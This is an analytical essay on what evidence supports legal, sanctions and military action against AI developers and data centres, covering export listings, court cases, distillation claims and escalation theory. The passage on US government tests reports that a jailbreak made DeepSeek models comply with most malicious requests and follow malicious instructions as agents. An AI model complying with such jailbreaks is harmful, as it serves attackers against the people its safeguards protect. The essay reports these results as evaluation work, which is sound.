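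Idris hired Thomas Tullius, an American chemist, who had samples from the ruins tested and reported no trace of EMPTA. The samples were taken months later and from different spots, so this did not settle the matter. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed this and none went. In 2004 the American commission on the 11 September attacks recorded that President Clinton and his advisers still defended their judgement, and that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment.

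The CIA's soil sample may have been genuine, and nobody has proved otherwise, but a trace of one chemical near the factory was weak support for the claim that it made weapons for al-Qaeda. The mistakes about the factory's products and owner are harder to excuse, because American officials could have checked both without revealing anything about the agent or the sample.

### From the factory to a data centre

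A data centre would be even harder to judge than the al-Shifa factory. Chemists could look for residues in the factory's ruins, but a missile strike on a data centre would probably destroy the records of what its computers had been doing. Ownership is also a poor guide to how a data centre is used, because a cloud company may rent the same building to a laboratory, a hospital and a ministry.

On 1 March 2026, drones struck three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The analysis describes this as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. Public information does not establish whether the sites were directly helping military operations, so outsiders cannot properly assess whether they were lawful targets.

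Once fighting has begun, the laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives. A data centre qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. State use alone is not enough, so a data centre that holds tax records remains civilian. One that runs an army's targeting software is probably a military objective. Intended future use can count, but a general fear that a laboratory's research might someday help an army is too speculative to show a definite advantage.

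Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify the target, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. UNIDIR warns that strikes on shared data centres can cause failures across civilian life. A night attack might spare the staff, as the strike on the al-Shifa factory mostly did, but it would still cut a hospital off from records stored there. None of these rules gives a state the right to start the fighting, so even a purely military data centre that would be a lawful target during a war can be off limits to a country at peace.

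A state that did have grounds for self-defence would strengthen its case by first complaining about the building it meant to attack, which the United States failed to do over the oil platforms. A complaint would give the owner a chance to answer and hospitals time to move their systems. It would also give the laboratory time to copy its models to another site, and attacking the building might then achieve little, even though the legal case for it was stronger.

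## What evidence do sanctions and export controls on AI firms rest on?

International law leaves governments largely free to stop their own companies from trading with a foreign AI developer, so domestic law mostly determines how much evidence they need. In the United States, that amount depends on which government list the developer is on. The list that can cut a developer off from American chips requires less public evidence than a Pentagon list with much milder direct effects.

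### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by American export controls, and Commerce usually refuses the licence. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

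The regulations require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can therefore list a company for what it might do, and can rely on secret intelligence to decide. It has to publish only a short reason for the listing, not the facts behind it.

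In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, one of China's leading developers of language models, and its subsidiaries to the Entity List. The department said in its notice that they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but it named no contract, customer or project. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis, and outsiders have no evidence with which to judge who is right.

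A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it, but it has to argue against facts it has not seen. Going to court is harder still, because a 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which American courts usually check whether an agency had evidence and explained its decision. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had listed over alleged forced labour, argued instead that the department had exceeded its powers. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing, without deciding whether the allegation was true.

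In November 2026 Commerce listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including the cloud provider Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny points out that Commerce did not say in the notice that any diversion had happened.

Investigators may have substantial evidence on Megaspeed. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, reports that they asked Nvidia for its sales records, inspected a site with Singaporean officials and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Officials have given no comparable account of an investigation into Apex. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, an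 article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

A government can also restrict trade without accusing anyone. That same month, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Commerce began requiring licences for AI chips going to five more countries. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* lists them as Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and notes an exemption for American companies. Officials no longer have to show evidence about a particular buyer, but an honest data-centre operator in Thailand now needs a licence because of what others may have done.

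### What European courts require

In the European Union, a person under sanctions can make the authorities produce their evidence. The EU's Court of Justice set out the rules in *Kadi II* in July 2013. In 2001 the UN had put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU had frozen his assets. When he challenged this, the European Commission gave him a summary of the UN's reasons but no evidence for them.

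The Court held that the authorities must give reasons specific enough for the person to answer. If the person disputes them, the authorities must show that they are well founded, and the person does not have to prove innocence. Judges must check that at least one reason that would justify the sanction by itself has a solid factual basis. In Kadi's case most of the reasons were detailed enough, but nobody had produced evidence for the allegations he denied, so he won. The UN had taken him off its list nine months earlier.

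*Kadi II* allows secret evidence, but the judges can read it and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If they find that it isn't and the authorities still refuse to disclose the evidence, the judges must ignore it. When the secrecy is justified, the authorities might give the sanctioned person a summary, and the judges consider how far the person's inability to respond weakens the evidence.

Later in 2013 the Court applied these rules to an accusation similar to one a government might make against an AI laboratory. EU governments had sanctioned Fulmen, an Iranian company, for allegedly installing electrical equipment at Fordow, a uranium enrichment site that Iran had kept secret until 2009. The governments said their information was confidential and did not show it even to the judges, and the Court ruled for Fulmen.

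Rulings like these give European officials a strong reason to use open sources. Intelligence services dislike sharing material with the EU courts in Luxembourg, and officials have made little if any use of a procedure for secret evidence that the General Court adopted in 2015. The files behind EU sanctions consist largely of press articles, company registers and web pages, which officials can show to the accused.

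Officials may first hear about a company from secret intelligence and then look for public material that supports the same conclusion. Judges can check that material, but it may not be what persuaded the officials. Public evidence can also be too weak to justify sanctions, as the General Court found in 2024 when it annulled the EU's original sanctions on the Russian businessmen Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman. Even after losing in court, the EU can impose sanctions again. Iran's national shipping line won its case in September 2013, and the EU sanctioned it again within three months, for different reasons.

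### Xiaomi's investment in AI

American judges have most closely examined the evidence behind the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies, which are subject to the Administrative Procedure Act. On 14 January 2021, the Pentagon named Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, a "Communist Chinese military company". An order by President Donald Trump barred Americans from buying shares in listed companies and gave existing shareholders a year to sell.

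The Pentagon gave no explanation at the time. After Xiaomi sued, the government produced a two-page memo containing two facts, both from the company's 2019 annual report. Xiaomi planned to invest heavily over five years in AI and 5G mobile technology, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, had also received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". According to the memo, the award came from China's industry ministry, which helped to manage "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian companies' work for military purposes.

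Both facts were largely accurate, but Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the restrictions in March 2021. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021) explains that Xiaomi's main competitors were also putting AI and 5G into their phones, and that Xiaomi's own products would have become obsolete without these technologies. The investment therefore did not distinguish a military supplier from an ordinary electronics company. The judge warned that the Pentagon's reasoning would allow it to list any Chinese company whose technology had a military use, and perhaps even American companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

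The award was little better as evidence, because over 500 entrepreneurs had received it since 2004, including the leaders of companies that made infant formula and chilli sauce. A local district had nominated Lei, and a committee from several ministries had chosen him.

The judge also found that the memo misquoted the law and did not explain how the two facts led to its conclusion. The law covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a ministry. The government argued that a common purpose could be enough, but the judge read the phrase to mean effective control or common ownership. Under that reading, no amount of evidence of investment in AI would have been enough, because it could not show who controlled Xiaomi.

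The ruling was preliminary, so it established only that Xiaomi was likely to win. But the judge had given the government the extra deference that courts allow on national security, and the government's lawyer said it did not plan to rely on further evidence. In May the Pentagon gave up the designation, and the court received a proposed final order in *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021). That month the same judge suspended the listing of Luokung, a Chinese mapping company.

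The case shows that open-source evidence can be accurate and still fail to prove the charge. Likewise, accurate evidence of a laboratory's chip purchases can fail to prove that it is seeking dominance.

### DJI, Hesai and Alibaba

The Pentagon now uses a newer law with a broader definition of a Chinese military company. Its annual list, called the 1260H list after a section of the law, can include companies that knowingly receive help from the Chinese government through programmes of its military planning bodies.

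The drone maker DJI challenged its listing, but in August 2026 an appeals court upheld the finding that it received state support (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*). The main evidence was a news article, which reported that China's economic planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and that these centres received subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers said it had received nothing through this status, but the court thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had.

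DJI's tax break is no better evidence of work for an army than Xiaomi's investment was, but it was enough to support the finding that DJI is a "Chinese military company" because the newer law made the charge easier to prove. Someone who reads that label will probably imagine much more than a subsidy, so public evidence can satisfy a court and still lead the public to overestimate what the government has shown.

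DJI won on another point. The Pentagon had also found that the company contributes to China's defence industry, but it had blacked out all of its explanation except the heading. The lower court relied instead on facts from elsewhere in the public record. Garcia held that it could not do so, because the secret explanation might have had nothing to do with those facts. The lower court may now read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it. Officials who want to defend a decision with public evidence must therefore include that evidence in their original reasons.

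In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), an appeals court ruled in favour of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. The lower court had treated a published article on the military uses of such sensors as part of the Pentagon's evidence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). The appeals court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified material and let it respond before relisting it as a Chinese military company. It did not decide whether the evidence was strong enough.

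The Pentagon argued that companies with advance notice might hide their links to the Chinese state. The court answered that Hesai was already on the list and knew it was under suspicion. A government could make the Pentagon's argument more convincingly about an AI laboratory, which might move its chips or delete records after a warning. But it would have to explain the danger in that case.

The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) keeps both companies on the list and gives new reasons. A 2024 amendment requires the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company. This improves on its silence about Xiaomi, but the justifications only state conclusions. Tencent is listed as "indirectly affiliated" with the Chinese military. Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, which also develop AI, are listed as having indirect affiliations with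 the commission that oversees state-owned companies, and affiliations with the industry ministry. The notice does not explain what these affiliations are. A company that asks the Pentagon to reconsider must supply evidence, so it may have to disprove a connection that the Pentagon has not described.

Alibaba and Baidu said they were put on the US military-company list by mistake, and Beijing accused Washington of defining national security too broadly, according to MLex's *China pushes back as US military-company list expands to Alibaba, Baidu, NIO* (2026). Alibaba sued, and on 26 October 2026 a federal judge stopped the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they shared lobbyists with Alibaba, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reports. Alibaba stays on the list for now. The judge wants to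 examine the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the listing itself, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026).

The Pentagon reached its conclusion about Alibaba months before publishing it. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects allegation as ‘no basis’* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that the deputy defence secretary told Congress in October 2025 that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on the list. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Accuses Alibaba, Baidu of Aiding China’s Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon posted a list naming all three in February 2026 and withdrew it within minutes. The Pentagon gave no explanation and published the final version in June. Diplomacy with China may explain the delay better than any change in the evidence.

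American companies can face equally thin accusations. *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a case over the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was a security risk, records that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its technology inside national security systems. By the time of the court's order, nobody disputed that the company had no such access. The public might never have learned of the mistake without the lawsuit.

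### Accusations against Chinese AI developers

Many accusations against Chinese AI developers never reach a court, and outsiders see only what the accuser chooses to show.

| Accusation and accuser | Grade of evidence | Reply | Measure by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek helps China's military and seeks restricted chips (unnamed US official, June 2025) | Weaker than a declassified claim | None from DeepSeek; Nvidia disputed part of it | No listing |
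| DeepSeek trained a model on banned chips (unnamed US official, February 2026) | Weaker than a declassified claim | Chinese embassy criticised US controls in general | No listing |
| Alibaba helps China's military against US targets (White House memo, November 2025) | Declassified claim | Alibaba called it nonsense | Pentagon listing in June 2026, for other stated reasons |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax copied Claude's outputs (Anthropic, February 2026) | Private equivalent of a declassified claim | DeepSeek had denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models | No listing |
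| DeepSeek's models are easy to misuse (Commerce Department, September 2025) | Open-source evidence | DeepSeek had admitted a similar weakness | No listing |

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services. The official also said the company had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in South-East Asia, but would not say whether it had succeeded. The official's most checkable claim was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and defence industry, but Reuters could not verify this number. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired chips.

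Even if the number is right, the inference from it is weak, as it was with Xiaomi's investment. DeepSeek gives its models away, so an army can use them without the company's help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on American and Chinese AI, says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. To show that DeepSeek willingly supported the military, an accuser would need something like a contract, or proof that its engineers had worked on a military system. The official may have had such evidence but did not show it.

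In February 2026 another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies may not buy. The official would not say how the government knew, and predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the chips. A lack of such signs therefore could not count against the accusation, just as the lack of a video could not count against American officials' 2022 accusation that Russia was planning a fake one. The claim was weaker still because the official was anonymous and so had not staked a reputation on it.

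In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo, drawing on declassified intelligence, that alleged Alibaba gave the Chinese military customer data and technical services. The newspaper could not verify the allegation. The Pentagon listed Alibaba seven months later, but its published reasons mention neither the data nor the services. Officials may have wanted to protect the intelligence, or they may have thought the connection they cited, with a ministry, would be easier to defend in court. Either way, the published reasons do not help anyone check the more serious allegation.

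### Company logs

American AI laboratories have evidence that governments often lack, because they record how customers use their models. Their main complaint is distillation, or training one model on another's answers to copy some of its abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed some 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek since January 2025.

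Logs could be very good evidence because they record the alleged copying itself. But the accuser holds them, and Anthropic published totals and a description of its methods, not the logs themselves. Publishing full logs might expose other customers and help copiers avoid detection. Anthropic said it identified the companies partly from internet addresses and account details, but outsiders cannot check how reliably these distinguish a laboratory from, say, a reseller with many Chinese customers.

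The model's own outputs are not strong evidence of copying either. DeepSeek's models have sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, but they could have learned to do so from the web, which is full of text that ChatGPT wrote. When DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* in 2025, it said that its base model had learned from web pages, some containing answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not copied them deliberately.

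Anthropic cites distillation in arguing for tighter American restrictions on Chinese laboratories, which compete with it. This commercial interest is a good reason for someone independent to check the logs, though it doesn't make them false. If they are accurate, they show that a competitor broke Anthropic's rules, and perhaps the law, but not that it works for the Chinese military or is close to automating AI research.

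The Commerce Department has made no export listing on these grounds. It added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, and that decision was about chips.

### Official tests of Chinese models

Outsiders can check the Commerce Department's tests much more easily. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. The testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that one DeepSeek model then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that in a separate test, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious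 instructions.

Outsiders who repeated the tests with a different jailbreak might find a smaller gap, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the difference. Earlier that month, DeepSeek had acknowledged in material published with its *Nature* paper that jailbreaks made its open model much more likely to give harmful answers.

These results are good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but they are not evidence about its chips or its ties to the military. The Commerce Department also has an interest in the outcome, because it promotes American AI exports while restricting Chinese companies. Publishing the results at least lets others look for bias. Several American states and federal agencies had banned DeepSeek from official devices, mainly over data security, months before CAISI published its findings, so the findings cannot have been the basis for those bans.

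Remler counts only three published Commerce assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, each of which came out weeks or months after the model's release. He wants future assessments within 72 hours of release, and he proposes a classified testing programme at the Department of Energy. Secrecy would make sense for tests on biological weapons, because the test details could help an attacker, but outsiders would then have to take the results on trust.

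### Has the United States sanctioned a Chinese AI developer since 2024?

Remler states that no Chinese AI developer has faced American sanctions "of any kind" since 2024. Official notices contradict this if export restrictions count as sanctions, as "of any kind" suggests they should. The Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, and Remler's study lists Zhipu among China's seven leading developers.

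His statement is correct only if "sanctions" means something narrower, such as a Treasury order freezing a company's assets. Even if he meant only the second Trump administration, which took office a few days after the Zhipu listing, that administration added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that has built large language models, to the Entity List in March 2025.

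The Pentagon's list is a weaker counterexample. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu two days before CNAS published the study. A listing excludes a company from Pentagon contracts and raises the risk of other restrictions, but, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains, it does not by itself impose sanctions or forbid trade. The listing of Apex in November 2026 did restrict trade, but it came after Remler wrote, and it applies to a subsidiary, not to Alibaba itself.

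The restrictions have not followed the public evidence. DeepSeek has faced repeated accusations and detailed official tests, but by late November 2026 it was on neither the Entity List nor the Pentagon's published list of military companies. Commerce has restricted Zhipu and given a one-sentence public reason. Zhipu is not on the Pentagon's list either, even though Commerce says the company's research helps to modernise China's military. The two departments do not necessarily disagree, since the Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate in the United States and may have a classified part. But an outsider could not tell from the two notices whether the government had strong evidence about Zhipu.

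## Does making the evidence public lower or raise the risk of escalation?

When a government faces a public accusation that it is trying to dominate the world with AI, publishing the evidence can make its reaction calmer or angrier. Much depends on whether the government can back down without disgrace, and whether other countries will press it to. Its reaction matters whether or not the accusation is true, because a government has armed forces, while a company on a sanctions list can sue.

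### How publicity can calm a crisis

Publicity can help expose a false alarm before anyone acts on it. In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea denied it but, after months of bargaining that also brought it American food aid, let American inspectors in. In May 1999 they found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor. Publication had made the suspicion hard for either government to leave unresolved, though it took the inspection to reveal the mistake. Publication also did some harm, because members of Congress who disliked an earlier nuclear deal with North Korea used the suspicion to threaten the deal's funding.

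Fewer people can challenge an accusation if it is kept secret. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. If officials had published the claim, the ship's owner, the Chinese government or amateur ship-trackers could have challenged it. But secrecy also made it easier for the United States to drop the plan, because it had made no public threat.

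With specific evidence, the accused also knows what it has to explain, such as why 40,000 chips at a named site stopped serving customers in June. The accuser could pass on the same details privately, but publishing them makes it harder for the accuser to change its demands later. Reid Pauly argued in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) that coercion often fails because the target expects punishment even if it complies. A laboratory's government is more likely to accept an inspection if the world knows exactly which question the inspection is meant to answer.

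Other governments can restrain either side, but only if they know what the dispute is about. A country friendly to both might offer to host talks, or tell the accused that its refusal to answer looks bad. It might also tell the accuser that photographs of cooling towers do not justify an attack.

### How publicity can inflame one

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who back down in a public crisis suffer political damage at home, which he called audience costs. In his model, two governments each wait for the other to back down, and the damage from doing so grows as the crisis goes on. If neither backs down early, both may reach a point where they would rather fight. But audience costs can also prevent a war. A threat is easier to believe when abandoning it would damage the leader who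 made it, so an opponent who might have called a bluff may concede instead.

Fearon's paper was mainly theoretical, and later researchers disagree about how large audience costs are. Michael Tomz (2007) ran a survey experiment in which Americans read about a president responding to one foreign country's invasion of another. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to send troops and then stayed out than when he stayed out without making a threat. Historical studies give the theory less support. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that leaders in real crises usually avoid threats so clear that they would be hard to back down from, and that the public cares more about the policy itself than about whether leaders do what they said. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) reviewed a series of great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided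 their outcomes.

Evidence can make backing down less politically damaging. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found in another survey experiment that Americans punished a president less for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. A government that had published its case against a laboratory could therefore back down fairly safely if inspectors found an ordinary cloud service. A president who had relied on secret intelligence could give the same reason, but voters would have no way to tell whether he had backed down because of new information or out of weakness.

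The accused government also has an audience, so it can lose face by giving in to a public threat. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) models this problem. A private threat is less believable because the accuser can drop it more easily, but it is also easier for the target to give in to. In the model, a private threat can sometimes win a concession as effectively as a public one, with less risk of war. Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he would impose the American line by force if a joint tribunal failed to agree. The tribunal's British member sided with the Americans, and Britain never had to yield to an open ultimatum. A single case chosen to illustrate a model is weak evidence, but it shows how a government can give way while appearing to do something else.

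Publicity can also remove deniability. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) uses archives to study covert intervention in conflicts from Spain in the 1930s to Afghanistan in the 1980s. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American intelligence picked up their Russian radio traffic, but the US government kept this secret, partly because officials feared that the public would demand retaliation against the Soviet Union. The Soviet government kept quiet for similar reasons. Carson concludes that rivals who can see each other's covert actions may cooperate in hiding them from everyone else, so that neither comes under pressure to widen the war. The documents are good evidence of what officials feared, but they can't show that disclosure would have led to a wider war, since both governments had strong reasons to avoid one anyway.

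Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising violations of a rule can tempt other states to cheat by convincing them that cheating is common. They supported a formal model with archives and interviews, and found that the United States sometimes kept intelligence on nuclear proliferation violations quiet for this reason. In AI, proof that a Chinese laboratory had begun fully automated research might persuade American laboratories to start at once. This danger is greatest when the accuser cannot stop the research it exposes.

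### A worked example

An example with invented units shows how these effects can oppose each other. Suppose a government privately demands that a rival stop a project. The rival would lose 10 units by complying. If it resists, there is a 0.7 chance that the government will carry out its threat, in which case the rival would lose 16. The expected loss from resisting is 11.2, so the rival complies.

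If the accuser makes the same demand publicly, humiliation makes complying 3 points worse for the rival. Resisting is now the better option, so the rival resists, and the chance of an attack rises from zero to 0.7. But public evidence might also persuade the accuser's allies to impose sanctions that make resisting 4 points worse.

| Demand | Cost of complying | Expected cost of resisting | Rival's choice |
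|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 10 | 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 | Comply |
| Public, no allied support | 10 + 3 = 13 | 11.2 | Resist |
| Public, with allied sanctions | 13 | 11.2 + 4 = 15.2 | Comply |

In general, the rival complies with the public demand if its loss from humiliation is less than its loss from sanctions plus 1.2, the margin by which it preferred to comply in private. The quality of the evidence matters mainly because it affects the sanctions. An unsupported accusation in a press conference might humiliate the rival as much as proof would, but it would probably win fewer allies for sanctions.

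Fearon's effect can enter the same calculation. If going public commits the accuser so firmly that the chance of an attack on a resister rises from 0.7 to 0.85, the rival expects to lose 13.6 by resisting, even without sanctions, and so it complies. But the firmer commitment also makes war more likely if the accuser has misjudged the rival. If the rival loses 4 rather than 3 from the humiliation, it will resist and face the 0.85 chance of attack.

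The example assumes that the rival knows all these numbers, makes a single decision and cannot retaliate. A real government might retaliate after an attack, or strike first because it expects one. It might also comply in public and move the project elsewhere. Sanctions are meant to make refusing worse for a government, but they can also make resistance more popular at home, which would make complying worse for it too. Most importantly, the example treats guilty and innocent rivals alike. An innocent rival has no project to stop, so it cannot comply unless the accuser offers an inspection or some other way for it to clear its name.

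Humiliation also depends on how the demand is made. *Can China Back Down?* (Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, 2018) reports a survey experiment in China about an island dispute with Japan. People were more willing to accept a retreat when the government cited United Nations mediation or the economic harm of war. An accuser that published its evidence and invited a neutral body to examine it would give Chinese leaders a better excuse for retreating than one that published the same evidence with a deadline.

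### Cuba, 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy kept his evidence secret for a week, then accused the Soviet Union publicly and struck a private bargain. On 16 October 1962 he learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He had publicly warned in September that he would not tolerate such missiles. On the first day of the crisis he told his advisers that he should have said the United States did not care, but that doing nothing after his warning would increase the risks. Audience costs from that warning were already limiting his choices before he published any evidence.

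The government kept its discovery secret for six days, and newspapers that had learned part of the story agreed to delay publishing it. Kennedy and several of his advisers initially leaned towards an air strike. By the end of the week he had chosen a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet Union time to reconsider. He said in December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours. A public announcement on 16 October would have brought immediate demands for action from Congress and might have led the Soviet forces in Cuba to hurry.

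Kennedy announced the discovery and the blockade on 22 October. American officials showed the photographs to allied leaders, and on 25 October the ambassador to the United Nations, Adlai Stevenson, displayed them in the Security Council. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, reminded Stevenson that he had shown the UN misleading photographs of an aircraft during the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba the year before. The new photographs still convinced most other governments. Latin American governments had already backed the blockade, and the UN's acting secretary-general, U Thant, asked both sides to hold back.

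The published evidence thus brought Kennedy support, but it doesn't explain how the crisis ended. On 27 October his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept this secret. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba in return for a public American promise not to invade. The secret promise made the deal easier for Khrushchev to accept, and its secrecy kept Kennedy from looking weak to voters and to Turkey. Secrecy probably helped Kennedy's image more than Khrushchev's, since the world saw the Soviet Union retreat but didn't know everything it had received in return.

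Kennedy might have avoided some of the danger by approaching Khrushchev privately first. He met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 18 October but did not mention the photographs. A week later the columnist Walter Lippmann criticised this as a failure of diplomacy. A private warning would have let Khrushchev withdraw missiles that he had never admitted sending, but it would also have given him time to finish installing them. An accuser would similarly worry that a private warning would give a laboratory close to automating its research time to finish.

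Checkable evidence also helped end the crisis. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, refused to admit UN inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships and American aircraft photographed them. Khrushchev could show that he was removing the missiles because they are large objects that people can count as they leave. A laboratory that stopped automated research would have no comparable physical evidence to show.

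### Al-Kibar, 2007

Israel showed the United States its photographs of the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar before bombing it in September 2007. President George W. Bush preferred to expose the reactor publicly and demand, under threat of force, that Syria dismantle it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, rejected public exposure and ordered the strike.

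Israel then said nothing, and Syria claimed that its air defences had driven off intruding aircraft. Israeli planners had expected President Bashar al-Assad to be less likely to retaliate if he could deny having lost anything important. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2009 that Olmert had asked Turkey's prime minister to tell Assad that Israel planned no further attack and would not draw attention to this one if Assad did not. Carson's theory predicts much the same behaviour, in which two enemies hide an event that both understand.

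Syria did not retaliate. The American government waited until April 2008 to publish its evidence, and officials said they had feared that earlier disclosure would pressure Syria to respond. Syria did not retaliate after the photographs appeared either, perhaps because seven months had passed.

It is unclear how much the silence helped prevent retaliation. Syria was much weaker than Israel, and it had not retaliated directly in October 2003, when Israel openly bombed a camp near Damascus. Assad also wanted to avoid explaining a reactor he had hidden from international inspectors. A government whose country's AI laboratory had been sabotaged would usually have no illegal project to hide, but it might still stay quiet to avoid admitting that foreign agents had got inside its most important company.

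The silence weakened the strike's legitimacy because for seven months outsiders could not judge whether Israel had destroyed a reactor or an ordinary military building. In the Cuban crisis of 1962, by contrast, other governments could examine the American case during the crisis, but two nuclear powers had to settle their dispute under public scrutiny.

### Publishing the evidence and admitting the sabotage

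A government can publish evidence about a rival's project without admitting that it sabotaged the project, or admit the sabotage while keeping most of its evidence secret. The two disclosures have different effects, and there are past cases of governments making both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Government acknowledges its action | Government stays silent about its action |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence largely public | Blockade of Cuba, 1962 | Cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant, around 2009–10 |
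| Evidence largely secret | Missile strike on the al-Shifa factory, 1998 | Strike on al-Kibar, until April 2008 |

In the Iranian case, UN inspectors had reported on the enrichment plant for years, so the world knew what worried the attackers even though neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility. Publishing evidence mainly affects whether other people think a response is reasonable. Acknowledging sabotage is more likely to create demands for revenge, because it tells the victim's public that a foreign state has harmed their country.

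A government that publishes evidence to win support for its accusation will have trouble denying any sabotage that follows. If Washington publishes evidence in February that a laboratory will automate its research in March, and the laboratory's cooling system fails a week later, people will suspect the United States even without forensic evidence. The more specific the published evidence, the fewer other suspects there will be. Denial may still help, because the victim can pretend to believe it.

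MAIM does not depend on the rival knowing who sabotaged it, but its defenders also want sabotage to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if talks fail, early escalations can themselves signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous failure in a training run is a poor signal, because even engineers who suspect an attack won't know whether to stop automated research or simply improve their security. The saboteur could solve much of this problem by privately claiming responsibility and telling the rival's leaders what to change. This would leave their public out of it, but the leaders would then have a confession they could publish.

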